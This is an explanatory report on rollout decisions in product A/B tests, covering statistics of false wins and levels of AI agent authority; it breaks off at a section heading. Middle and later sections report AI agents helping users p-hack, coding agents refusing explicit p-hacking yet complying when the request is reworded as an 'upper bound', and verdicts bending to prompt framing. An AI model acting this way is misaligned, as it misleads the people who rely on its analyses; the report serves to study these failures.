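# Human sign-off and pre-registered rules for rollout decisions in product experiments

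## What a ship decision is and who can make it

A ship decision is a company's choice, at the end of a product experiment, to release the tested change to all intended users, hold it back, or drop it. The experiment is usually an A/B test, in which the company shows some users a new version of a web page, app screen or ranking algorithm, keeps the old version for others, and compares how the two groups behave. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were each running more than 20,000 such tests a year. The three companies count tests differently, but even with a generous allowance for that, the figure implies dozens of decisions every working day at each company.

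People have usually made these decisions, often in a launch review, a meeting or formal step where they decide whether a tested change goes to all users. Since 2025, AI agents have been able to do much of the same work. An agent here is a system built on a language model that calls tools and can act on other systems. It can fetch the result of a test, interpret it and switch the new version on for everyone. It is an open question whether a named person should still have to approve that last step, a requirement called sign-off. The question is easier to discuss once the test and the decision are broken into their parts.

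### How an A/B test works

Suppose an online shop has redesigned its checkout page. Software randomly assigns each user to a control group, which sees the old page, or a treatment group, which sees the new one. Users see the same page if they come back later. Each group has 50,000 users. In the control group, 5,000 users (10.0%) buy something, compared with 5,200 (10.4%) in the treatment group.

The shop can attribute the extra 200 buyers to the page because assignment was random. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives an example of how a comparison without random assignment can mislead. Users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions, because heavy users run into more crashes and are also more likely to stay. A random split puts roughly equal numbers of heavy users in both groups,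 so they cannot distort the comparison. The two groups also have to run at the same time and at a fixed ratio, so that a weekend or a sale affects both alike, and the test should last at least a week.

The share of users who buy is the shop's success metric, the measure the change is meant to improve. A sensible shop also names guardrail metrics, which the change must not worsen by more than a stated margin. Failed payments and loading time are obvious candidates for a checkout page. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which extra links under the advertisements raised revenue but slowed the page and worsened measures of user engagement. A team that looked only at revenue would have shipped that version. Bing instead kept the links and showed slightly fewer advertisements to make up for the space the links took, which earned tens of millions of dollars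 more a year with no net effect on users.

Success and guardrail metrics need different tests, as Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) argue for the music service Spotify in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. In one of their examples, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play, and podcast minutes are the guardrail because the extra music listening might replace podcast listening. The data must show an effect above zero on music minutes and that any loss of podcast minutes is smaller than the margin. Seeing no loss is not enough, because a small test can easily miss one. Spotify also checks the experiment itself, for example whether the numbers of users in the two groups match the planned split.

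To judge whether the 0.4-point difference at the shop could be luck, an analyst can compare it with its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one random split to another. The standard error is about 0.19 points. Dividing 0.4 by 0.19 gives a z-value of about 2.1, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) defines the p-value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming that the change has no effect and that the other assumptions of the model hold. Most companies call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so the new checkout page narrowly passes. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from just above zero to nearly 0.8 points.

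People deciding whether to ship a change want to know the false positive risk, which is the probability that a change with a significant positive result has no real benefit. This risk depends partly on how often changes of this kind work, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean that there is a 4% chance that the change does nothing. Kohavi and colleagues found that misreading in a testing vendor's documentation and in books on the subject.

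Then there is power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. For the customary power of 80% and a threshold of 0.05, the same paper gives a rule of thumb for the number of users each group needs:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the metric and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. With a base rate of 10%, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the shop wants to detect a gain of 0.4 percentage points, δ is 0.004 and n is 90,000 users per group. The shop had only 50,000 per group, so a true gain of that size would reach significance only about 56% of the time. Because δ is squared in the formula, detecting a gain half as large would take four times as many users. The checkout result is positive and significant, but it came from a test too small for the effect the shop wanted to detect, which is a common situation.

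The shop shows two pages at once by using a feature flag, a switch that determines which users get which page. The code for both pages is already on the shop's servers, so releasing the new page to everyone only requires changing a setting, as does returning users to the previous version (a rollback). Because neither requires deploying new code, an agent with the right permission can do either in a single call.

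Companies rarely release a change to half their users in one step. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a ramp, a stepwise increase in the share of users who receive a change. Employees or beta users come first, then perhaps 1% of the general population, 5%, 10% and so on. Small steps limit the damage from a bad change, but they have little statistical power, so they can reveal large failures but miss subtle ones. Kohavi and Longbotham therefore recommend starting with small percentages to catch egregious errors, then splitting users evenly to measure the effect. If the result is positive, a second ramp can extend the change from the test group to all users.

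### Six acts in one decision

Shipping the shop's new checkout page involves six acts: reading the result, judging it, authorising the release, carrying it out, watching it and, if necessary, reversing it. A person, a fixed program (ordinary software that applies a rule somebody has written) or an agent can perform each act.

| Act | Person | Fixed program | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | An analyst opens the dashboard | A script puts both purchase rates and the p-value in a daily report | The agent queries the platform and summarises the result |
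| Judging | A product manager weighs the gain against the guardrails | Code compares each metric with its threshold | The agent interprets the metrics and concludes that the page should ship |
| Authorising | A named person signs off | The platform clears the release once preset conditions hold | The agent clears the release on its own conclusion |
| Carrying out | An engineer changes the flag | A scheduler raises the share of users step by step | The agent changes the flag through a tool call |
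| Watching | An engineer follows failed payments | A monitor compares failed payments with the margin | The agent checks the metrics at intervals and looks into anomalies |
| Reversing | An engineer switches the flag back | The monitor switches it back once failures pass the margin | The agent concludes that the page is at fault and switches it back |

Programs were handling parts of rollout decisions before agents were. In 2020, Kohavi and colleagues described automated ramps and automated shut-downs of badly failing experiments, with data scientists involved in perhaps one test in twenty. Spotify's platform has a program that turns the results for all the metrics into a "shipping recommendation". The main difference between a program and an agent is that a program always returns the same answer for the same numbers, while an agent may not.

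Real systems mix the columns, sometimes within a single act. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta staff retrieve and diagnose the results of their experiments. The language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, conventional code computes every figure in the results, and people make the launch decision. *AgentX* (2026) describes how the video company Kuaishou divides the work between agents. One agent monitors the metrics of a running test and signals when the test is ready for a decision, and another agent makes the decision. The monitoring agent's instructions forbid it to change the experiment or trigger a rollout.

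A company can also leave people out of all six. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published a reference design in which an agent reads the test result, treats a significant gain as proof and starts the rollout. LaunchDarkly, a feature-flag platform, then watches the guardrails. It extends the change to all users if the monitored stages pass without trouble and otherwise switches the flag back. A person sets the goal at the start and gets a report at the end. AWS demonstrated the design in August 2026 on a demo shop with simulated visitors, so the demonstration is evidence that the system works but little evidence of how good its decisions would be with real customers.

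Authorising is the only one of the six acts that gives permission rather than doing work. A person can keep that role while software does the other five. A product manager who reads the dashboard every morning has not authorised anything if the platform releases the page regardless.

### How much an agent may do

An agent's authority over a release comes in four levels.

1. Recommend. The agent reports that the checkout result supports a release, and why, but can change nothing. Meta's agent is at this level or slightly below it, since its job is to supply and explain the results.
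2. Prepare. The agent drafts the flag change or the rollout plan, and a person has to start it. Optimizely (2026), a testing platform, added an agent in September that works this way at the other end of the process: it turns an idea into a complete A/B test, which a person then reviews and starts.
3. Execute with approval. The agent submits the release, a named person approves it, and the agent carries it out. GrowthBook's *AI-Native Development* describes this arrangement at another testing platform, where agents' actions pass through the same approval workflows and permissions as those of the team.
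4. Execute within limits. The agent releases changes without approval for each one, inside bounds that people have set: which flags it may touch, how fast the share of users may grow, which guardrails stop it. The AWS design belongs here.

Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse because both require a person's approval before a release, but they give the agent different permissions. An agent that can only prepare a release has no access to the live flag, so it cannot release the page even if it is faulty. An agent that executes with approval has that access, so only the platform's block prevents it from releasing the page before a person approves.

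A company can also choose different levels for different parts of the decision. The shop could let an agent restore the old checkout page on its own when payments start failing, but only let it make recommendations about releasing the new one.

### Where a person can judge

Only the fourth level removes human sign-off. People can still use their judgement at that level, before the test and after the release.

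Before the test, they can approve a pre-registered rule, which sets out in writing which results lead to which decision. The shop's rule might be to release the page if the share of buyers rises with a p-value below 0.05 and failed payments stay within their margin, and otherwise to hold it. They don't yet know the result, so they can't tailor the criteria to it, but they have to foresee what will matter. Daley and colleagues want launch decisions to rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed in advance, even at a company where people make the final decision.

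Sign-off in the strict sense means approving the result after the test. The approver sees the 10.4% against 10.0% and the p-value of 0.04, and can consider factors the rule left out, such as a change of payment provider due next week. The release can't go ahead until they approve it.

The remaining option is to review releases after they happen, one at a time or in batches. By then, customers have been using the new checkout page for days. The reviewer can order a rollback and correct the rule for later tests, but it is too late to protect those customers from a bad page.

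Suppose an agent finds that the checkout result satisfies a rule people approved before the test. Should the release still wait for a named person to authorise it, or is it enough that people approved the rule and will review the release afterwards? The answer might depend on how strong the evidence is, how much harm a wrong release could do, and how much of that harm a rollback would undo.

The question has become practical because the platforms now let agents work on every stage of an experiment. In June, Optimizely (2026) announced a connection that lets tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor manage flags, query experiment data and take action. GrowthBook 4.4, released in 2026, lets an agent compare a result with the team's criteria, declare the winner and end the experiment, and approval steps in the rollout are optional.

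## How often a single positive result is wrong

The new checkout page beat the old one with a p-value of 0.04. A product manager, a fixed program or an agent acting on that result could release a page that does nothing for the shop. Part of that risk comes from luck in the random split. The share of ideas that work, the significance threshold and the power of the test determine how large that part is.

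### From success rates to false wins

Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work and 900 have no effect. With 80% power, 80 of the 100 good ideas win. At a threshold of 0.05, 5% of the 900 useless ideas also produce a significant difference, but in half of those cases the new version looks worse. That leaves 22.5 false wins, or 2.5% of the 900. The company sees 102.5 wins, so the false positive risk is about 22%.

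The general formula follows from Bayes' rule:

false positive risk = (α/2 × π) / (α/2 × π + power × (1 − π))

Here α is the significance threshold and π is the share of ideas that have no effect. Of the ideas that have no effect, 2.5% win, and these make up 22% of all wins.

Kohavi and colleagues collected published success rates, meaning the share of ideas that a company believes truly improved its main measure. For each rate, they calculated the risk that a single positive result is wrong.

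| Source of the success rate | Ideas that work | False wins at 80% power | At 50% power | At 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% | 37% | 59% |
| Netflix, Booking.com, Google Ads | 10% | 22% | 31% | 53% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% | 22% | 41% |
| Avinash Kaushik, a writer on web analytics | 20% | 11% | 17% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

These success rates are rough, since companies count differently and nobody knows the true figures. A company with good records can estimate its own rate from how often its tests win, as Kohavi suggests in a comment on the paper. If its tests have 80% power and 5% of them win, about 97% of its ideas have no effect and nearly half of its wins are false positives.

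*False Discovery in A/B Testing* reports similar figures, estimated from the results of 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. It estimates that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level came from changes with no effect. At the looser 10% level, the estimate is 28% to 37%. These rates are high mainly because about 70% of the changes had no effect, and less because of low power. They include significant losses as well as wins, so they don't directly measure how many releases were mistakes.

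The checkout page's win is more likely to be false than the table suggests. If 10% of the shop's ideas work, about 29% of its wins at 56% power are false, but that figure is an average over all p-values below 0.05, and results close to the threshold are weaker evidence than average. With a z-value of 2.1, the data are at most about nine times as probable under a real gain as under no gain (the maximum is e^(z²/2), reached if the true gain equals the observed one). The odds before the test were nine to one against the page, so it has at best an even chance of being a real improvement. If a third of the shop's ideas worked, as at Microsoft, the risk of a false win would still be at least 18%.

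### The price of a repeat test

One remedy is to run the test again with newly assigned users and release the change only if it wins both times. About 0.6 of the 900 useless ideas would win twice (2.5% of 2.5%), as would 64 of the 100 good ones (80% of 80%). The false positive risk falls from 22% to about 0.9%, but the company loses 36 good ideas instead of 20.

The repeat uses little extra traffic because only the 100 or so winners need one. A company could instead run every test with twice the users and a threshold strict enough to let through as few useless ideas as the repeat does. It would keep about 77 of the 100 good ideas, but the doubled traffic would include the roughly 900 tests that never win. A milder option is to lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, which takes about 50% more users at the same power and reduces the risk to about 5%.

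Companies can also repeat only the tests with doubtful results. Kohavi reports that Airbnb's search team set its threshold at 0.01 and repeated tests with p-values between 0.01 and 0.10. Under that policy, the checkout page would need a second test.

Microsoft describes a Bing team that changed a little-used menu for filtering search results by date. The team ran a test only to rule out bugs and was surprised by a highly significant rise in user satisfaction. Although a first check found no fault and the team was in a hurry to decide, it ran the test again with more traffic and newly randomised users. This time almost every engagement measure was flat. The team still released the menu, which was reasonable because it had only wanted to confirm that the change did no harm.

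### Looking more than once

All these figures apply only if the shop reads the result once, at a sample size it chose in advance. In practice, people check the dashboard while the test is running. Even if the new page has no effect, the p-value rises and falls as users arrive, so someone who stops the test the first time it drops below 0.05 is acting on a chance fluctuation.

According to Spotify's glossary entry *peeking problem*, checking a result five times at a 5% threshold raises the true error rate to about 14%. The rate would be higher if the looks were independent, but each look includes the data from earlier ones. Half of these errors are false wins, so 63 of the 900 useless ideas win instead of 22.5. With 80 real winners, the false positive risk is about 44%, or slightly less because extra looks also catch a few more good ideas. An agent that reads the result every hour for two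 weeks looks 336 times.

Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that a test of a useless change will cross the significance threshold if it runs long enough, so stopping at the first crossing can push the false positive rate toward 100%. At 10,000 observations, a common size for a web test, the rate can already be more than double the nominal one. Kohavi and colleagues recall that the testing platform Optimizely once showed results almost in real time and recommended stopping a test when its results became significant.

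One way to prevent this is to fix the sample size in advance and wait until the test reaches it. Miller notes in *How Not To Run an A/B Test* that looking at the results early then does no harm, provided nobody stops the test because of what they see. Someone who wants to stop early can use a stricter threshold. According to Miller's table, keeping the true error rate at 5% requires a reported significance of 1.4% for five looks and 1.0% for ten.

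With always-valid inference, users don't need to count how many times they check the results. Johari and colleagues define an always-valid p-value as one that, if the change has no effect, has at most a 5% chance of being at or below 0.05 when the user stops the experiment, whatever the reason for stopping. The same holds for every other threshold.

Each time new users arrive, their method calculates how probable the data would be if the change had some effect, averaged over a range of plausible effect sizes, and divides this by how probable the data would be if the change had no effect. The result is significant once this ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 when the threshold α is 0.05. If the change does nothing, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games. His expected wealth stays at one dollar, so his chance of ever reaching 20 dollars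 is at most one in 20, however long he plays. The always-valid p-value at any moment is one divided by the highest ratio so far, or 1 if the ratio has never risen above 1.

The guarantee can require more users. In a comparison based on more than 40,000 real experiments, the sequential test sometimes finished earlier than a fixed-size test but could also need two to three times the sample. The fixed-size test had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers gave it the correct effect size to plan for. When they made that effect size wrong by 30% to 50%, the sequential test was usually much shorter.

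Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) tested a related method at Adobe in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*. They simulated 10,000 tests in which both groups saw the same version. With continuous monitoring, the ordinary test's false positive rate climbed towards 100%, while the anytime-valid method's stayed below 5%. The anytime-valid method also needed two to three times as many users to reach the same power.

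They also applied both methods to 2,089 real tests. The ordinary method with continuous monitoring found 901 significant results, and 308 of those were not significant under the anytime-valid method. Some of the 308 were probably real effects that the more cautious method missed, so a third is an upper estimate of the share of the 901 that came from peeking alone. Both groups of researchers had commercial ties to a platform that sells the method they recommend, one to Adobe and the other to Optimizely. Those ties might have influenced which comparisons the researchers chose, but they don't affect the mathematical guarantee.

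If a company can set its review dates in advance, it can use a group sequential test, which plans a fixed number of looks at the data. This test had the highest power of the error-controlling methods that Maharaj and colleagues compared. An agent that checks results at unplanned times would violate the test's requirements.

### Why winners look better than they are

Even when a winning change does work, the test usually overstates the gain, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. At the shop, the standard error is 0.19 points, so the observed gain must reach about 0.37 points to be significant. Suppose the true gain is only 0.2 points. The test would then find a significant win about 18% of the time, and every such win would show a gain of at least 0.37 points, nearly double the true one. The average observed gain among those wins would be about 0.48 points. Tests that underestimate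 the gain wouldn't reach significance, so they wouldn't bring that average down.

A significant result is more likely to be wrong when the test has low power. Kohavi and colleagues cite work by Gelman and Carlin showing that, with power below 10%, the chance that a significant result has the wrong sign approaches 50%. Kohavi and colleagues also discuss a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors converted on the old page and 12 of 75 on the new one, an apparent gain of 337% with a p-value of 0.009. The test had about 3% power to detect a more plausible 10% gain. Even if a third of all ideas worked, the risk that this result was a false positive would be 63%.

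In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) checked a similar claim with new data. An article in the *Journal of Consumer Research* had reported that rounding the corners of elements on a web page raised the click-through rate by 55%, based on 919 visits (p = 0.037). They compared square and rounded buttons on three websites, with about 1.9 million to 2.9 million users each. The estimated gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

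The same researchers report that relative gains in the thousands of tests they have reviewed are typically under 1% and rarely above 2% or 3%. The checkout page's gain from 10.0% to 10.4% is a relative gain of 4%, which is another reason to doubt it. Even if the page helps, the shop should expect a gain of less than 0.4 percentage points after release. This matters when the new page costs money to maintain, and when a manager adds up the gains from a year of winning tests to estimate what they earned.

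### Faults that no p-value reveals

A p-value accounts only for chance in the random split. Relying on it for a rollout decision means assuming that the split was random, that the logs are right and that the test period represents what comes later.

The easiest check is to compare the sizes of the groups. Suppose the new checkout page fails to load on some old phones, and the shop loses all record of 2,000 visitors who would not have bought anything. The treatment group then has 5,000 buyers among 48,000 users, or 10.4%, so the entire gain appears without one extra sale. The difference in group sizes reveals the problem, because a fair split would produce a gap as large as 50,000 against 48,000 less than once in a billion tests. Experimenters call this a sample ratio mismatch, and they should disregard the result until they find the cause.

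Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues found mismatched group sizes in another study from the rounded-corners article. Advertisements with curved shapes received 65,495 impressions and those with sharp angles received 83,331, although the design called for equal shares. Google's advertising system chooses who sees each advertisement, so the split was not random. Kohavi and colleagues also describe a test at the Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, where rounding the corners of a donation box seemed to reduce the measured outcome by 15%. The staff found this implausible and asked a statistician, who discovered that a bug had made the treatment group's share of the data drift between 50% and 100%.

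Equal totals don't rule out a problem in one metric. Microsoft describes a test at its news site MSN in which users in the treatment group liked the new version and opened the homepage more often. These additional loads were slower than the rest, which made pages seem to load more slowly overall. A team that took the metric at face value could have rejected a change that users preferred. In a test at Skype, the change made call logging more reliable in the treatment group only, so many metrics moved for reasons unrelated to callers' experience. Microsoft recommends adding metrics for the quality of the logs and checking the number of observations behind each metric.

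Deliberately unequal groups can also mislead, which matters early in a ramp. Kohavi and colleagues simulated a change with no effect on a highly skewed metric, such as nights booked on a travel site. False signs of harm appeared 2.35% of the time when each group had 10% of users, close to the expected 2.5%, but 5.42% of the time when the control group had the other 90%. A rule that stops the ramp at the first sign of harm would therefore stop too often. Making the control group the same size as the treatment group avoids most of the problem.

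Two further errors are related to time. The first is the novelty effect, in which users respond to a change because it is new. Regular customers might explore the redesigned checkout page for a few days and then return to their old habits, so a two-week average would overstate the lasting gain. An analyst can check for this by plotting the gain against the number of days since each user first saw the page, or by analyzing new customers separately, since they have no habits to break.

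The other fault is that a test misses harm that appears after it ends. If the new page makes it easier to order the wrong size, the sale counts on the first day, but the return might come three weeks later. A two-week test would record a gain in purchases and miss the refunds. The shop can run the test longer, or keep a small group of customers on the old page after release and compare them with the rest some months later.

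Repeating the test gives little protection against most of these faults. The 0.9% figure is valid only if chance alone can make a useless change win twice. If the page drops visitors from the logs or causes late returns, the second test will have the same error as the first.

### The KEEP ratchet

A false win can also affect later tests. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how this can happen in a system that improves the recommendation models of DASHEN, a gaming-community app owned by the Chinese company NetEase. Agents propose a change to a model and write the code. A fixed program starts the changed model's training and then scores the model offline, using recorded data instead of live users. Engineers still choose which candidates go on to an online A/B test.

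The score combines measures related to clicks and watch time. The program subtracts the current baseline model's score from the candidate's. If the difference reaches a threshold and no guardrail metric worsens too much, the program returns the verdict KEEP and adds the candidate's code to the baseline. For a somewhat smaller gain, it returns PACK and stores the candidate without changing the baseline. It discards all other candidates.

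The program can mark a candidate KEEP after a single run, so a candidate that has no effect can pass on a lucky measurement. Later candidates then build on its code and have to beat the new baseline. Because the program accepts only apparent gains, the recorded results improve whether or not the model does. Zhang and colleagues call this the KEEP ratchet.

Suppose, for illustration, that 800 useless candidates each have a 4% chance of passing by luck, and that those that pass show an average apparent gain of 0.0012. The system would accept about 32 of them and record a total improvement of about 0.038, even though the model had not improved.

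The actual archive contains 1,586 completed evaluations from two parts of the app, and 1,583 of them have a usable score difference. Records of which threshold applied at the time are incomplete, so Zhang and colleagues used a common reference threshold of 0.001.

| | Single- and two-column feed | Immersive-video feed |
|---|---|---|
| Measured differences | 810 | 773 |
| Interquartile range of the differences | 0.001257 | 0.001201 |
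| Differences that reached 0.001 | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Evaluations that ended in KEEP | 3.82% | 5.03% |

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the measured differences. It is slightly larger than the threshold in both feeds, so a gain no bigger than the ordinary spread between candidates could change the baseline. That spread includes both real differences in quality between candidates and noise, since the same model's score can vary from one run to the next. Separating the two would require repeated runs of the same model.

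The program had an optional safeguard that raised the threshold when repeated runs varied widely. In the configuration that Zhang and colleagues audited, this noise calibration was disabled, and the archive held no record of run-to-run variation for the program to use. The program used the fixed threshold instead of refusing to change the baseline.

The archive therefore shows that the mechanism existed, but not how many of the acceptances were false. The low acceptance rates don't mean that few were false, because a strict filter can still let through mostly lucky candidates if few good ones reach it. Nine launch reviews reported gains from online tests, which suggests some of the progress was real. But the records don't reliably link the offline candidates to the changes that went online, and the reported gains have no confidence intervals.

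Zhang and colleagues recommend that such a system repeat a promising evaluation before changing the baseline, and leave the baseline unchanged when it has no measure of the noise. They have not tested these safeguards.

Online A/B tests are less exposed to the ratchet because each one measures the control group afresh, so a lucky score does not carry over. But once the shop has released the useless change to everyone, it is part of the control version in every later test, and nobody tests it again without a reason.

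## What can go wrong when an AI agent reads the result

An unlucky random split or a bug in the logs misleads a person and an agent alike, but an agent can also add errors of its own. Suppose the shop's product manager asks an agent whether the new checkout page won. The agent could report a wrong number, such as 10.6% buyers when the data show 10.4%. It could choose the wrong analysis, such as counting only the second week because the page did better then. Or it could get the right number from the right analysis and still draw the wrong conclusion, such as that a p-value of 0.04 proves the page works.

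Meta's ABTest Agent, an agent for experimenters, is designed mainly to deal with wrong numbers. In use, it also helped some people choose the wrong analysis. The evidence on wrong conclusions comes from studies outside Meta.

### Numbers from code, choices from the model

Because a language model is inconsistent and sometimes makes up figures, Meta lets it choose the procedures but leaves every calculation to fixed code. Daley and colleagues give the example of a team that asks for a report on its experiment every morning, with anything unusual flagged.

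The model first loads a skill, a set of written instructions for one kind of task. Under these instructions, it must find out which dates have complete data and request results for only those dates. The tool that fetches the results rejects dates outside the experiment's lifetime and skips any that the platform has excluded. The agent's standing instructions also require a data-integrity check with every request for results. A template program blocks the report if a section is empty or a table or figure has no link to the output of an analysis tool. The model has to repair the report before anyone receives it.

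In an earlier version, the model wrote Python code to fetch and combine data. This was slow and costly, and mistakes appeared only when the code ran. Meta replaced most of it with tools that accept a fixed set of arguments. The model can still write Python for unusual analyses, where a mistake could produce a wrong number. The answers improved after Meta also limited the agent's reference library to documents that experts had checked, because the company's wider documentation was partly outdated and contradictory.

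The template made repeated reports more alike in a test on the three most-used report types. This consistency helps a team compare today's report with yesterday's, but consistent reports can all contain the same error.

The agent has 97 skills, and 52 of them deal with whether a result can be trusted. These cover statistical validity, diagnosis of odd results, how users are assigned to groups, data readiness, and incidents. Only 12 skills are for retrieving and analysing results, but those requests make up 45% of the agent's use. Health checks and diagnosis account for 20%, and questions about what a metric means account for 15%. The rest is exports, troubleshooting and conceptual questions. Meta's team had expected more demand for automated decisions, but most users wanted the agent to fetch a result. Its errors therefore matter even at a company where people decide every launch.

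In the best example of the agent's usefulness, someone asked it to investigate a metric that looked wrong, and in ten minutes it found that the metric was counted twice on days when experiment versions rotated. No skill covered the problem, and the model wrote queries against the source tables to find out when the inconsistency began. Daley and colleagues estimate that the investigation would otherwise have stayed open for a day. This is a single case, picked by the people who built the agent, but it shows that fixed code can work as written and still return a wrong total when the data contain duplicates.

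| Error | At the shop | What fixed code does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | The report gives 10.6% buyers instead of 10.4% | Prevents it if the code and the logs are correct |
| Wrong choice of analysis | The report covers only the second week | Rejects impossible requests but runs any valid one |
| Wrong conclusion | The report calls the page a proven success | Does not prevent it |

If the model fails to load the skill it needs, it never sees the instructions, and no error message appears. Meta also connected the agent to a question-and-answer forum to draft first replies. There it had no template to fill and no analysis output to cite, and the share of correct answers, as graded by a language model, fell "meaningfully". Daley and colleagues see this as their clearest evidence that the template keeps the agent reliable, but they give no figures, and forum questions may be harder than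 requests for a report.

### Searching for a win

Experimenters want their changes to win, and Meta's agent sometimes helped them look for a win in ways that undermine the test. It recommended removing days when the change had done badly. One user asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Another explained that the result would become significant without a certain date and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it. Such prompts occasionally worked, but Daley and colleagues don't say how often.

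P-hacking means trying analyses until one produces a small enough p-value. Every number can be correct, but the fault is in choosing which one to report after seeing them all.

Suppose the new checkout page has no effect and the test ran for 14 days with equal traffic. The planned analysis would show a false win 2.5% of the time. If the agent removes whichever day was worst for the new page, the chance rises to about 6%. If it instead checks all eight seven-day periods, the chance that at least one shows a significant gain is about 9%. That chance would be higher if the eight periods didn't overlap.

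The user can then ask the same question about other metrics. If each search has a 9% chance of a false win and the searches are independent, the chance of at least one false win in k searches is:

1 − (1 − 0.09)^k

Searching five unrelated metrics raises the chance of at least one false positive to about 38%. Repeating those five searches in each of four countries makes 20 searches and raises the chance to about 85%. These searches take 160 comparisons, which an agent can run in one session. Metrics are usually related to each other, so the real figures would be somewhat lower.

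For the company that tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work, searching every seven-day period on five metrics would make about 340 of the 900 useless ideas look like wins. Even if all 100 good ideas also won, more than three quarters of the wins would be false, compared with 22% when the company reads each result once as planned.

A company can correct for multiple comparisons by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 160 comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0003, and the test needs a sample about two and a half times as large to keep the same power. The correction also requires knowing how many comparisons the user tried, so someone who sees only the winning week in the launch review can't apply it.

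None of this is new to statisticians, but searching used to be limited by the hours an analyst needed to cut the data 160 ways. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) warns that agents make such searches fast and cheap while widening the range of hidden choices behind a published result. On artificial economic data with no real effect, the search procedures in the open-source toolkit *p-hacking-skills* found a significant result in 33% to 97% of attempts, typically in about a second or less. The toolkit's own developers produced these figures, and the economic studies it imitates allow thousands of alternative analyses, far more than most A/B tests. Even so, computing time is clearly no longer an obstacle to such searches.

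### How the wording of a request gets past a refusal

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents would refuse to p-hack. According to the summary in *p-hacking-skills*, they ran 640 sessions with two agents, one based on Claude Opus 4.6 and one on GPT-5.2 Codex. The agents analysed data from four published studies that had found no effect or almost none. The prompts differed in how they presented the research and in how hard they pushed for a significant result, with four levels of pressure.

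Both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts. When a prompt openly asked for significant results, they refused and called the request scientific misconduct. But both complied when another prompt presented the same search as a way to express uncertainty, asking them to explore alternative approaches and report the most significant estimate as an upper bound. They wrote loops that ran through combinations of statistical settings and ranked the results by significance. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) adds that the estimates became more inflated when the study design left more room for choice.

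The Meta user who asked for valid reasons to remove a date was making a similar request. An A/B test leaves an agent fewer choices than most political science data do, because random assignment settles which users to compare. But the agent can still choose the metric, the period and the group of users. The newer versions of both models may respond differently to the same words.

A manager can trigger such a search without meaning to cheat, simply by asking a reasonable question about the checkout page, such as "How large could the gain be at best?" The correct answer is the upper end of the confidence interval, nearly 0.8 percentage points. If the agent instead reports the largest gain it found after trying 160 analyses, a reader who sees only the final figure may not know the difference.

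### Right numbers, wrong conclusions

An agent can also go wrong after the analysis is finished. Balani and Panda gave a language model fixed summaries of statistical results, so it had no analysis to choose. They varied only the instructions. A neutral prompt asked for a balanced description, an "honesty" prompt asked for a frank assessment, a third prompt told the model to look only for weaknesses, and a fourth told it to search hard for any sign of a meaningful result. They collected 30 answers for each combination, 480 in all, and a language model judged whether each answer's conclusion was wrong.

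| What the data showed | Neutral | Honesty | Only weaknesses | Any positive sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large enough sample | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No clear effect, in too small a sample | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

When told to look only for weaknesses, the model almost always cast doubt on a real effect, for example by citing the sample size or calling the results suspiciously uniform. A manager who asks an agent to be brutal about the checkout test could therefore end up rejecting a good page.

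The 100% in the last row comes mostly from the model calling the result a clean or credible finding of no effect, which so small a sample can't establish. Despite the pressure to find something positive, the model had mostly declined to claim an effect and noted that the sample was small. The judge was strict, and some readers would call this careless wording rather than a wrong conclusion. But the difference between failing to detect an effect and showing there is none matters for guardrail metrics, where a small test can easily miss harm. An agent that reports "no effect on payments" after a test on 1% of the shop's customers is claiming something the agent doesn't know.

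In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish the choice of analysis from the verdict, the step at which a decision rule turns the estimates into a claim. They tested both in 20 independent runs of Claude Code and Codex on a hypothesis about immigration and social policy. A blog article for Codex users, *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), reports that a prompt favouring the hypothesis raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90% without changing the statistical analysis. The agents left out the decision rule instead of loosening it. If this is how verdicts go wrong, a company would do better to put the rule in the platform's code than in the agent's instructions.

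The article also reports a test in which Codex checked whether published findings could be reproduced. A prompt that encouraged confirmation raised its accuracy on reproducible findings from 62% to 74% but lowered its detection of irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%. At a company where nine ideas in ten have no effect, a similar shift would add many more false wins than real ones.

### Chance in an agent's notes

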